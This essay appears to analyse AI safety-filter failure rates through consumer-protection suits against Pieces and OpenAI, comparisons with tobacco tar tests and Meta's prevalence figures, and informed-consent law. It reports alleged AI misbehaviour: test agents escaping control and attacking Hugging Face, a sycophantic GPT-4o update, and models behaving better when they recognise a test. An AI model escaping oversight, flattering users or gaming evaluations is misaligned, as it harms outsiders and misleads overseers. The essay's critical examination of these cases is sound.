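In 2024 Texas settled with a company over a published AI error rate. Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals were using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%. It also advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number written differently. (A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.)

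The state alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and might have violated its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. That law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes. The settlement imposed none, and no court ruled on the allegations. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement.

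The settlement requires Pieces, for five years, to clearly disclose what any such measure in its advertising means and how the company calculates it. Alternatively, Pieces can have an independent auditor substantiate the figure, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

A hospital can learn little from even an accurate error rate if the company doesn't define its terms. Pieces had announced that its software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If "1 in 100,000" refers to summaries, a rate just below that would mean about 54 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries. If it refers to individual statements, and a typical summary contains 20, it would mean about 1,080. The hospital would also need to know what makes an error "severe". An invented allergy that a nurse notices before giving any medicine might count under one definition and not another.

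The method matters because such a low rate is very hard to measure. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At five minutes each, that would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. A company would be strongly tempted to use an automated checker instead. But if the checker caught only 60% of severe errors, a true rate of 1.5 in 100,000 would look like 0.9 in 100,000, and the company would advertise a false claim.

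An auditor can catch that mistake without the company publishing its whole method, which could suit safety filters because a detailed account of the tests might help attackers. But parents may still misunderstand the figure even if an auditor confirms that a filter fails in 1 of every 227,000 chats. Texas let Pieces choose between a definition and an audit. A company selling a safety filter to the public should usually provide both, because people need to know what a rate counts and whether it is true.

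### Florida quotes OpenAI's technical report

The states suing OpenAI in 2026 make a broader argument, mostly by contrasting what the company told the public about safety with what it allegedly knew. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, is the clearest example, because much of its evidence of what OpenAI knew comes from the company's own publications.

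Florida says OpenAI markets ChatGPT to families as safe, and cites OpenAI's statement on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". It also describes advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a farm, fix cars and write self-care plans, and alleges that the ads don't mention that ChatGPT can be wrong.

Florida contrasts these with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI wrote that the model "may generate undesirable content such as giving advice on committing crimes" when given unsafe input. Florida treats this as proof that OpenAI had known of the danger since at least 2023. It similarly uses OpenAI's 2025 admission that an update to GPT-4o had made the model's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

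OpenAI could answer that it didn't hide what it published. That reply has some force, and Florida overstates its case in alleging that OpenAI makes no effort to tell the public about ChatGPT's dangers. OpenAI had a help page about errors and had admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. Florida has a stronger argument when it claims that OpenAI never warned people that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence unprompted. The GPT-4 report describes what can happen when a user asks for something unsafe, and a parent could read it and still not expect the chatbot to bring up self-harm or violence first.

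Florida misuses some figures itself. It cites the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues to say that AI misdiagnoses its users as often as they would misdiagnose themselves. But the models in that experiment did well on their own, and the comparison group could consult its normal sources. Florida's underlying point holds, since patients did no better with a chatbot, but Florida blames the model for a failure that arose in the interaction between the model and its users.

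The law lets Florida seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Published failure rates could be good evidence of what the company knew or should have known. The total penalty would depend heavily on what a court counted as a violation. Ten deceptive advertisements, counted as one violation each, would cost the company at most $100,000, while a separate violation for each of a million users could in theory cost it $10 billion.

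### Eight more states, and California

On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks. They also say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more.

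Arkansas has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Tim Griffin, said the company told people in the state that ChatGPT was safe when "they knew ChatGPT had significant risks and limitations". According to Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, the state wants refunds for users, penalties, and a court order to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. These demands go much further than the Pieces settlement, which let Pieces keep selling its product but changed how it could advertise.

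OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company as adding that "no system can be perfect" and that it will keep building safeguards with experts. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT with stricter safeguards for teenagers that August.

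These protections may well be better than many competitors', and they bear on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. They are a weaker answer to a charge of deception, which depends on what parents thought they were getting. A parent who saw "no system can be perfect" next to the claim about keeping teenagers safe might have supervised more closely, but the same words given to reporters after a lawsuit came too late to change what parents had believed.

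California sued on November 16 over a different set of assurances. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. California says that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, says the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

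A group of state attorneys general also relied on OpenAI's own disclosures when they wrote to the company about the attack in August. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the agent was running "without production classifiers" meant to stop dangerous hacking. Switching off a filter during a test can be sensible, because engineers need to know what a model can do without it. But the test environment then becomes the main remaining protection, and according to the letter, OpenAI hadn't confirmed that the environment was secure.

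California may find it harder than Florida to show that ordinary customers were misled in a way that mattered to them. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals might not have switched to a competitor after learning that OpenAI's research computers were poorly isolated. Those most at risk were outsiders such as Hugging Face. This may be one reason California also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a claim about harm to the public at large.

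The claims in all of these suits are still allegations. Even so, the suits give companies a reason to worry about candour, since a state can use a frank technical report to prove what a company knew. A company could remove the contradiction by toning down its advertisements. A cynical company might prefer to withdraw the report, which would leave the advertisements just as misleading but make the deception harder to prove. That might fail, because states can request internal documents. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that the coalition had already requested information from OpenAI by June.

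### Can a system card correct an advertisement?

OpenAI's best argument from its technical documents would be that anyone could read them. The FTC considers whether people can get the missing information elsewhere and how familiar they are with the product. Journalists read system cards and report the worst results, so a parent might learn about a weakness without reading a system card.

This argument is probably too weak for parents. If fine print at the bottom of an advertisement may be insufficient, a table on page 150 of a system card should usually count for less. The argument is much stronger for a business buying an AI agent. Its engineers can be expected to ask for attack rates, and the seller could reasonably give them a short sales pitch and send the system card with the contract.

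OpenAI could also defend the post's wording. "Helps keep teens safe" is a weaker claim than "keeps teens safe", and parental controls presumably do help. Advertisers can use exaggeration that nobody takes seriously, but a parent is likely to take a claim about a child's safety seriously. Whether "helps" is enough depends on how parents understand it. To find out, researchers could show the post to several hundred parents and ask how often they think ChatGPT responds badly to a teenager in distress. If many answered "never" or "almost never", and OpenAI's own tests showed otherwise, Florida would have good evidence that the post was misleading.

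A company can avoid most of this trouble by stating the limitation next to the claim. If its safeguards still weaken in long conversations, it could add "These protections work less well in long conversations." That sentence is short enough for most people to understand, and parents would learn from it what to watch for.

### Honest but unfair

A company can pass the deception test and still break consumer-protection law. Florida also bans unfair practices and accuses OpenAI of those too. Under the test the state cites, an injury to consumers is unfair if it is substantial, consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided it, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

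The last condition resembles the difference between the two ladders. A buyer who is warned that "a rung may break" isn't deceived, but still doesn't know which rung to avoid. A published failure rate helps a company meet this condition only if people can use it to protect themselves.

Florida argues that people can't avoid ChatGPT's dangers because OpenAI doesn't disclose them. This argument is risky because it suggests that a better warning would solve the problem. A better warning probably wouldn't protect a teenager in crisis, and a warning to users wouldn't help the people a gunman shot, although a court might not count those victims as consumers. Florida would do better to argue that people can't avoid some of these injuries however much OpenAI discloses, so the company should have prevented more of them.

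### "Safeguards may fail"

The wording of a caveat can mislead even without a number. In US securities law, for example, a public company can mislead investors by describing a risk as something that might happen when it already has. If hackers steal a bank's customer data and the bank tells investors a month later that hackers "could" steal it, a reader will assume that no theft has occurred.

Investors and chatbot users have different legal protections, but the FTC's account of omissions leads to a similar conclusion. Even a true statement can need another fact to keep people from drawing the wrong inference. Saying that a new filter "may" fail is not misleading, though, if the company has tested it thoroughly and found no failures.

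A company that has measured failures is in a different position. Suppose its filter should stop 1,000 harmful chats a day and misses 2% of them. It can expect about 20 misses a day, and if the misses are independent, the chance of a day with none is about 1 in 600 million. If this company says only that "our safeguards may fail," it is presenting as a possibility something it can expect every day.

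The same word is accurate for an individual user, whose harmful chat has a 2% chance of getting through. The problem is that one sentence describes both the user's uncertain risk and the company's near-certain total of failures. The company could instead write: "Our safeguards fail every day. In our latest tests, they missed about 2% of conversations they should have stopped."

OpenAI's statement about long conversations was better than a bare "may". OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that safeguards can become less reliable, which made it fairly clear that this had already happened, though it didn't say how often. The sentence Florida quotes from the GPT-4 report is more ambiguous. An engineer would probably read "may generate undesirable content" as describing behaviour OpenAI had seen in testing, as Florida does. A parent could easily read it as a lawyer's precaution about something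 that had never happened.

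## Published figures accused of misleading: cigarette tar and harmful posts online

An accurate safety figure can mislead people for years. Cigarette companies advertised how little tar a machine drew from their cigarettes, and many smokers switched brands because of those figures, which turned out to mean very little for smokers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports how rarely people see posts that break its rules, and 33 states accused it of using those reports to misrepresent how well it moderates content. The case against Meta's figures is less clear and closer to the argument over AI filters.

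### The smoking machine

In the 1950s, researchers showed that smokers had a higher risk of lung cancer and that painting tobacco tar on mice could cause tumours. Public health officials reasoned that cigarettes with less tar would cause less cancer. The FTC specified a standard test in which a machine smoked each brand and recorded its tar and nicotine. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), the tar readings for American cigarettes fell by more than 60% over about 50 years, but the disease risks of smoking did not fall.

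Cigarette makers lowered the tar readings partly by cutting tiny holes in the paper around the filter. The testing machine left these holes open and drew gently, so a good part of each puff was air. Smokers could easily cover the holes with their lips or fingers. They could also draw harder, which pulled in more smoke and less air.

Most smokers were addicted to nicotine. When a cigarette gave them less of it, they took larger or more frequent puffs, or smoked more cigarettes, until they got roughly their usual amount. Researchers call this compensation. Smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so smokers who compensated also inhaled roughly their usual amount of tar.

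Suppose half of each machine puff is air drawn through holes in the filter, and the machine records 6 milligrams of tar. A smoker who covers the holes gets about 12 milligrams from puffs of the same size. If the puffs are also 25% larger, the smoker gets about 15 milligrams, or two and a half times the advertised figure. The maker could bring the machine reading down to 3 milligrams by enlarging the holes, and this smoker would still get 15.

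Scientists can estimate how much nicotine people take in by measuring cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Studies of smokers in the general population also found little or no relationship between a brand's machine-measured nicotine and the cotinine in its smokers' blood.

The companies knew about compensation early. The National Cancer Institute cites a 1961 industry document on how smokers tried to maintain their nicotine intake. Companies also learned that people stopped buying cigarettes that actually delivered less, so they set out to design ones that would measure low on the machine but still give the smoker a full dose. By 1975, tests on smokers had shown that light and regular cigarettes delivered the same amounts of tar and nicotine. CancerNetwork quotes David Burns, senior scientific editor of the 2001 review, as saying that this was "the perfect cigarette" from the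 industry's perspective.

The evidence on disease was harder to interpret. Several studies of different populations had found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar brands. But people who choose a "light" cigarette for their health may also be more likely to quit or cut down later. If researchers recorded smoking habits only at the start of a study, the benefits of quitting would look like benefits of the cigarette.

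The American Cancer Society ran two large studies more than 20 years apart. Smokers in the later study used brands with much lower tar readings, yet their lung cancer risk was higher, even after researchers adjusted for how much and how long they had smoked. Two groups recruited decades apart could differ in other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive on its own. Together with the cotinine results, though, it is strong evidence that cigarettes with low readings gave smokers little or no protection.

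The tar readings probably also did harm, because companies marketed low-tar brands to smokers who were thinking of quitting. Some of these smokers switched to low-tar brands, which didn't protect them, when quitting would have. A low published failure rate for a safety filter could similarly persuade a parent to let a child use a chatbot that the parent would otherwise have forbidden.

The history of the tar test gives reason to doubt that a compulsory standard test would solve the problem with AI failure rates. A government agency, not the industry, specified the tar test, and health officials endorsed low-tar cigarettes in the 1960s. Once companies knew exactly how the machine smoked, they could design cigarettes to produce low readings on it. An AI company could do the same with a fixed set of prompts, perhaps without intending to, if its engineers kept whichever changes improved the score.

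Almost every US state sued the tobacco industry in the 1990s. Stan (2026) notes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that the settlements cost hundreds of billions of dollars and transformed how companies marketed cigarettes. Stan argues that lawyers have since used the same methods against social media companies and are now using them against AI companies.

### From a share of views to a share of people

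Meta's main measure of harmful content is prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Reviewers label samples of content, and Meta publishes an estimate for each kind of violation.

A small share of views can reach a large share of people. If prevalence is 0.05% and someone sees 2,000 posts a week, they will see

2,000 × 0.0005 = 1 harmful post a week on average.

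The chance of seeing at least one harmful post follows the same formula as the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in repeated tries. The table assumes harmful posts are spread evenly among users.

| Posts seen in a week | Average number of harmful posts at 0.05% | Chance of at least one at 0.05% | Chance of at least one at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 10% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 63% |
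| 2,000 | 1 | 63% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99% | More than 99.9% |

Harmful posts are surely not spread evenly. If every user sees 2,000 posts a week, a prevalence of 0.05% could mean that one user in ten sees ten harmful posts a week and the rest see none. A parent who wants to know whether their child is likely to be in that tenth can't learn this from the prevalence figure.

The states made a related complaint in their lawsuit against Meta. According to Social Media Today, they alleged that Meta's public reports gave low rates of harmful content but left out the company's own user surveys. Meta said that hate speech made up only 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views. In an internal survey, according to the complaint, an average of 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users reported witnessing hate speech or discrimination.

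The survey and prevalence figures for Instagram could both be right, even though the first is nearly 200 times the second. If 0.1% of views contain hate speech, someone who sees 214 posts has a 19.3% chance of seeing some. Many users presumably see more posts than that in a few days, so it is surprising that so few people in the survey reported seeing any.

This may be because hate speech is concentrated among certain users, or because people scroll past it or forget it. Users may also count posts that Meta's rules allow, which would raise the survey figure. The survey therefore doesn't show that Meta measured prevalence wrongly. A better argument for the states is that Meta knew almost one in five users reported seeing this material, but published only the number that made it seem as if hardly anyone did.

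The earlier figure of one filter failure in every 227,000 chats has the same problem. Someone who has 20 chats a day would experience a failure about once in 31 years if harmful chats were spread evenly. But a person in crisis may have many harmful chats. The filter misses 4.4% of these, so someone who has 50 in a year has roughly a 90% chance of at least one miss, if the misses are independent.

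Meta's figures on wrongful removals show even more clearly how the choice of denominator can make an error rate look small. The Post Millennial describes a report in which Meta said its mistaken removals made up around one in ten of all its removals, and fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content published. The article's headline used the second figure, though the first would be more useful to someone whose post Meta has just taken down.

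That report also shows how much the grading matters. Measured prevalence had risen for adult nudity and violent content on both services, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. If that is right, users may have seen no more harmful content than before. A change in labelling could also lower measured prevalence without making anyone safer. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it has begun using AI tools to help measure prevalence and that its next reports will reflect this, so readers will also need to be careful when comparing figures from before and after that change.

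### Meta's defence of its reporting

Prevalence gives more weight to a post that a million people see than to one that nobody sees, and it doesn't depend on what users remember. It is probably a good way for Meta to tell whether its moderation is improving, provided the labelling stays the same.

Meta also had the accounting firm EY check the figures. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), EY concluded that the metrics for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated under Meta's criteria. This is good evidence that Meta didn't make the numbers up. But because EY applied Meta's own criteria, it didn't judge whether share of views is the right figure to give parents.

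In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the company's reporting on prevalence a "model". The states listed this among more than 100 statements they considered deceptive. Meta replied that it was an opinion protected by the First Amendment. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that there was a real dispute about whether this and similar statements were commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect if it is misleading.

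The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, rejected all seven of Meta's main arguments for ending the deception claims before trial. She did not decide that any particular statement was deceptive, partly because neither side had given her a full list of the statements.

The judge's reasoning matters for companies that publish failure rates. Meta argued that the states needed surveys or market research to prove that its statements would mislead consumers. The judge disagreed, because the meaning of a statement such as "I disagree with calling our products addictive" is plain. But a figure such as "10 or 11 views in 10,000" isn't misleading on its face, so a state that challenged it would probably need evidence of how people understand it. The same is likely true of "2% attack success".

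Meta also argued that its executives' remarks on earnings calls were for investors, not consumers. The judge let the claims about those remarks continue because Meta knows that journalists widely report them. An AI company could face the same answer if it argued that its system card was only for researchers.

Meta then tried to use Section 230, the US law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (2026) reports that the judge ruled in July that four of the states could present evidence that Meta had made false statements about its content moderation. A company's claims about its moderation are its own speech, even when users wrote the posts it moderates.

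### Two verdicts in New Mexico and a national settlement

New Mexico has won two cases against Meta in its own courts. In March 2026, the jury in the first case, which was about children's safety, found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had unfairly taken advantage of children's inexperience. The penalties came to $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal (Fortune, 2026). In August, a judge ordered the company to pay a further $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes, after ruling that it had contributed to the state's youth mental health crisis (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026).

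The two amounts total $942 million. The Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that Meta's 2025 profit was about $60 billion. At that rate, the company earned $942 million in less than six days.

The second case was much more expensive. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that jurors decided Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, about subjects including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation. The finding doesn't establish that the prevalence figures were among the lies.

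State law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. If each lie had counted once, Meta would have owed at most $130,000. But Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that the jury found 43,899,720 violations, which raised the maximum to about $219 billion. In October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or roughly $570 per violation. Florida's suit against OpenAI raises the same question of how to count violations.

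The national case ended without a verdict. The trial began on August 18, and eight days later the states announced a proposed settlement. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says that Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to court approval. With a separate agreement in Texas, the total could reach about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta (2026) presented the agreement as an extension of its longstanding efforts to support teenagers and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures.

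The states had mainly accused Meta of designing its services to keep children hooked and hiding what it knew about the harm. The settlement leaves those accusations unproved and the dispute over prevalence unresolved. But it would prohibit Meta from making further misleading statements about its safety features. An independent auditor would get broad access to the company's information and could take concerns directly to the states. This audit would be more demanding than EY's because the auditor could presumably ask about the results Meta chose not to publish.

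The settlement also creates a new safety figure, because Meta would have to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours. This promise is useful, but the figure covers only what teenagers report, not everything they see. A fast response also isn't necessarily a good one, so if Meta someday advertises that it "met its 90% target", parents should ask what happened to the reported posts.

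### How well the comparison fits AI filters

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October have clearly learned from the Meta case. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' claims resemble those Meta settled. For example, the states say the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app were part of a false appearance of safety.

As with cigarette tar readings, companies usually measure AI failure rates under conditions unlike ordinary use. Meta's prevalence figure for harmful posts is better in this respect, because Meta samples what people actually see. Its weakness is that Meta chooses the denominator, as AI companies do for their failure rates.

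In both older cases, critics also pointed to a second, less flattering internal measurement. Tobacco companies had tests on real smokers, and Meta allegedly had its survey. An AI company might have an estimate of how often its complete system fails in real conversations. If that estimate is much higher than the published laboratory rate, the company would have trouble explaining why it released only the lower one.

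But a safety filter does far more good than a ventilated cigarette. Smokers could learn almost nothing about their exposure from tar readings, while Anthropic's first classifiers stopped the great majority of jailbreaks in testing. That is a large improvement even if skilled attackers succeed several times as often as those tests suggest. There is also no evidence here that AI companies have deliberately built filters to pass tests and fail in use, as tobacco companies did with cigarettes. A similar result could occur by accident, though, if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

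Compensation also works differently. Nearly all smokers wanted the nicotine that the new cigarettes seemed to reduce, so they had a reason to get around the design. Most chatbot users never ask for anything a filter should block, but the few who do may keep trying until they succeed. In their case, a low failure rate per attempt could offer about as little reassurance as a low tar reading.

Prevalence is also a poor model for the rarest and worst failures, because it counts every view of a given kind of violation equally. That is reasonable for insults or nudity, where harm probably rises roughly with the number of people who see them. But one missed request for help with a biological weapon could matter more than a million missed insults, and an average over all conversations would hide it almost completely.

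According to the National Cancer Institute, tobacco companies' internal documents describe cigarette filters that could remove particular toxins and treatments that reduced cancer-causing chemicals in smoke. The companies never developed these into products with proven health benefits. Because they insisted that smoking caused no disease, they couldn't advertise a safer cigarette without admitting that their existing ones were dangerous. AI companies have mostly avoided this problem, since a company that has already admitted its filter fails can tell customers when it has built a better one.

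## What informed consent requires and who can give it

A company that discloses how often its filter fails may argue that its users accepted the risk. Even a good surgeon's operations sometimes go wrong, so courts and philosophers have worked out in some detail the conditions under which a patient has really accepted a risk. Few filter disclosures come close to meeting those conditions, and some of the people a filter protects can't consent at all.

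### From disclosure to consent

In *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) break consent into seven elements. The patient must be competent and must act voluntarily. The doctor must disclose the important facts and recommend a plan, and the patient must understand both. The patient must then decide in favour of the plan and authorise the doctor to carry it out.

Suppose a chatbot company shows every new user the sentence "Our filter misses about 2% of the self-harm conversations it should stop" above a button marked "I agree". This discloses the failure rate, but not what a miss can lead to or what the user could do instead. Many users probably won't understand the sentence, as the research on warnings suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reports that many people who join medical trials don't understand statistics about risk even when they are explained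 in plain language. A doctor who notices the confusion should at least try again. A banner provides no way to detect confusion, but a chatbot could ask users to describe the risk in their own words before letting them continue.

Some philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough for informed consent. If a doctor explains the treatment simply and the patient chooses not to listen, the consent may still be valid. On this view, an adult who skipped a clear, prominent sentence about the filter could still have consented.

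Authorisation is harder to find among chatbot users. A patient who agrees to surgery intentionally gives the surgeon permission to cut. Most people who tap "I agree" just want to use the chatbot, and those who scroll past a published failure rate haven't even tapped to accept it. Beauchamp and Faden reject the idea that a patient's silence after a disclosure counts as consent, although doctors have often made this mistake. When a 1982 survey asked American doctors what informed consent meant, only 26% mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and most seemed to think it meant explaining things to the patient.

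Beauchamp and Faden also distinguish this kind of personal authorisation from approval that only satisfies an institution's rules. A user who clicks "I agree" may give only the institutional kind of approval, and a contract may still bind them, within the limits that courts place on waivers. Conversely, a thoughtful 16-year-old could understand the risk well but have no legal power to accept it.

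Even a genuine authorisation has limits. Bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving a doctor general permission to do whatever seems appropriate. Chatbot companies often change their models and filters, and someone who accepted a 2% miss rate in March hasn't accepted a new version's 4% rate in June.

### Why no percentage is small enough to ignore

Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old clerk with back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, operated on his spine without telling him that about 1% of such operations cause paralysis. Canterbury became paralysed from the waist down the next day, after a fall from his hospital bed, and never fully recovered. Spence said he didn't mention the risk because doing so might frighten patients away from surgery they needed.

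In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected the rule that doctors need to tell patients only what other doctors usually tell them. It held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant in deciding whether to have the treatment. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and what will probably happen without treatment.

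The High Court of Australia's *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992) applied a similar test to a much smaller risk. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since childhood. Surgery on that eye caused inflammation in her good eye, which then lost its sight. This complication occurs in about 1 in 14,000 such operations. Her surgeon operated with proper skill, but he hadn't warned her of the risk, and she won more than A$800,000.

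Whitaker had questioned the surgeon "incessantly" about complications and had asked whether someone could cover her good eye during the operation. Under the Australian test, a risk also matters if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. That standard could be demanding for an AI company, which may know a great deal about a user. If its systems have repeatedly detected that someone is suicidal, a statement written for all users seems inadequate for that person.

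The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) adopted both parts of this test and added that a percentage alone can't establish how important a risk is. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. She had a 9% to 10% chance of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her doctor thought that serious injury to the baby was very unlikely and that most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, so she didn't mention it. The baby's shoulder did get stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy.

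The judgment puts the chance of brain damage or death from a trapped umbilical cord at less than 0.1%, apparently as a share of births in which dystocia occurs. If so, the chance for a woman like Montgomery before labour was less than

10% × 0.1% = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

The lower courts focused on the small chance of a grave injury. The UK Supreme Court thought that dystocia itself was important enough to disclose, since it is an emergency that can injure the mother and require frightening procedures. Reporting a filter's failure rate also involves deciding which event to count. Most users would want to know if a chatbot encouraged a suicidal person, whether or not that person survived, though a company might say nothing about misses because very few lead to a death.

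The table combines these cases with others that the D.C. Circuit cited.

| Danger | Chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulder dystocia (*Montgomery*) | 9% to 10% | Doctor should have disclosed it |
| Death, paralysis or other injury | 3% | Doctor should have disclosed it |
| Loss of an eye | 1.5% | Doctor not liable |
| Paralysis (*Canterbury*) | About 1% | Left to a jury |
| Loss of hearing | 1% | Doctor should have disclosed it |
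| Perforated oesophagus | 1 in 500 to 1 in 250 | Doctor not liable |
| Inflammation of the good eye (*Rogers*) | About 1 in 14,000 | Doctor liable |
| Aplastic anaemia, a blood disease | 1 in 800,000 | Doctor not liable |

The percentages don't explain these results well. Some of the doctors may have won for other reasons, and the D.C. Circuit also cites the lost-eye case for the rule that doctors don't have to mention dangers the patient already knows about. Still, a company can't assume that a failure rate is too low to mention just because it is below 1%, or even below 0.01%.

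The California Supreme Court's *Arato v. Avedon* (1993) is more helpful to companies that would rather not publish a failure rate. Miklos Arato, a 42-year-old contractor, had pancreatic cancer. His doctors told him that most people with the disease die of it, and that his cancer would be incurable if it returned. They gave him no survival statistics, although he had said on a form that he wanted to know the truth. After he died, his family argued that he would have refused chemotherapy and put his business in order if he had known how few patients survive five years.

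A jury found that the doctors had told Arato enough, and the California Supreme Court let that verdict stand. The court refused to require doctors to disclose any particular kind of information, partly because statistics about a group are a poor guide to one patient's case. Arato's case was unusual, since his surgeon had found the tumour by chance and apparently removed all of it. A safety filter's average miss rate is similarly uninformative for someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night.

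The court in *Arato* treated survival statistics, which describe a disease, differently from the dangers of a treatment. California doctors must still disclose a known risk of death or serious injury from a treatment they propose. A filter's failures are a danger of the company's own product, so *Arato* supports explaining them in words more than it supports withholding them.

The UK Supreme Court would probably not accept a company's reliance on its system card. It said that doctors don't fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely collecting signatures. But none of these decisions binds an AI company, and the comparison is imperfect. The D.C. Circuit and the California Supreme Court both relied on patients' trust in their doctors, which goes beyond ordinary commercial dealings. Software buyers usually expect less, but a company that encourages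 people to confide in its chatbot about their health invites some of the same trust.

### Accepting a risk without accepting carelessness

Whitaker's surgeon was liable for failing to warn her even though he had operated competently, and a surgeon who warns a patient fully but operates carelessly is also liable. In *Brady v. Urbas* (2015), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered whether a surgeon accused of negligence could show the jury that the patient had consented. A lower court had followed Virginia's highest court, which wrote that a patient may consent to risks but "does not consent to negligence".

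Evidence about the risks themselves can still help the surgeon. In *Mitchell v. Shikora* (2019), a patient sued after surgeons cut her colon, which they said was in an unexpected place. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court had explained in *Brady* that consent is generally irrelevant to such a claim, but that an operation's known risks may help a jury decide what competent care is. If careful surgeons sometimes cut a colon, the cut alone doesn't prove carelessness. An AI company could fairly make the same argument about a single conversation that its filter missed.

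The filter discussed earlier misses 2% of 50,000 conversations about suicide a year, or 1,000, and a $5 million improvement would reduce the misses to 250. If users accept the filter's risk in the way that patients accept the risk of surgery, they accept the 250 misses that would remain after competent work. The other 750 happen because the company didn't make a cheap improvement, and disclosing them doesn't make them unavoidable. If the improvement would cost $300 million instead, a careful company might reasonably decide against it, and users could consent to a miss rate close to the full 2%.

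Adults sometimes knowingly accept a danger that someone could have removed. People buy older cars with fewer airbags because they are cheaper, and we would normally say they have consented to the extra risk. But these buyers know that safer cars exist, whereas a chatbot user who reads "our filter misses 2%" may assume that the company can't do better. Suppose the company has 50 million users, so the $5 million improvement would cost ten cents per user. Users would need to know that too before they could meaningfully accept the extra misses, just as patients need to know about the alternatives to an operation. A company that drafts such a disclosure will probably find it easier to make the improvement than to publish it.

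### Who is able to consent

An adult who is well, has other options and bears the risk personally can consent most easily. If a company describes the danger clearly, it can reasonably let such a person choose a looser filter.

Consent is more doubtful when a person lacks alternatives. Someone might confide in a free chatbot, for example, because the wait for a therapist is nine months. Philosophers disagree about a similar case, where a poor patient joins a risky drug trial because it is the only way to get the medicine. One argument for accepting the patient's consent is that a rich person whose only hope is an unpleasant drug can surely consent to take it. On that view, the person waiting for a therapist can consent too, since the chatbot company didn't create the shortage. But the company should be especially careful not to exploit the shortage.

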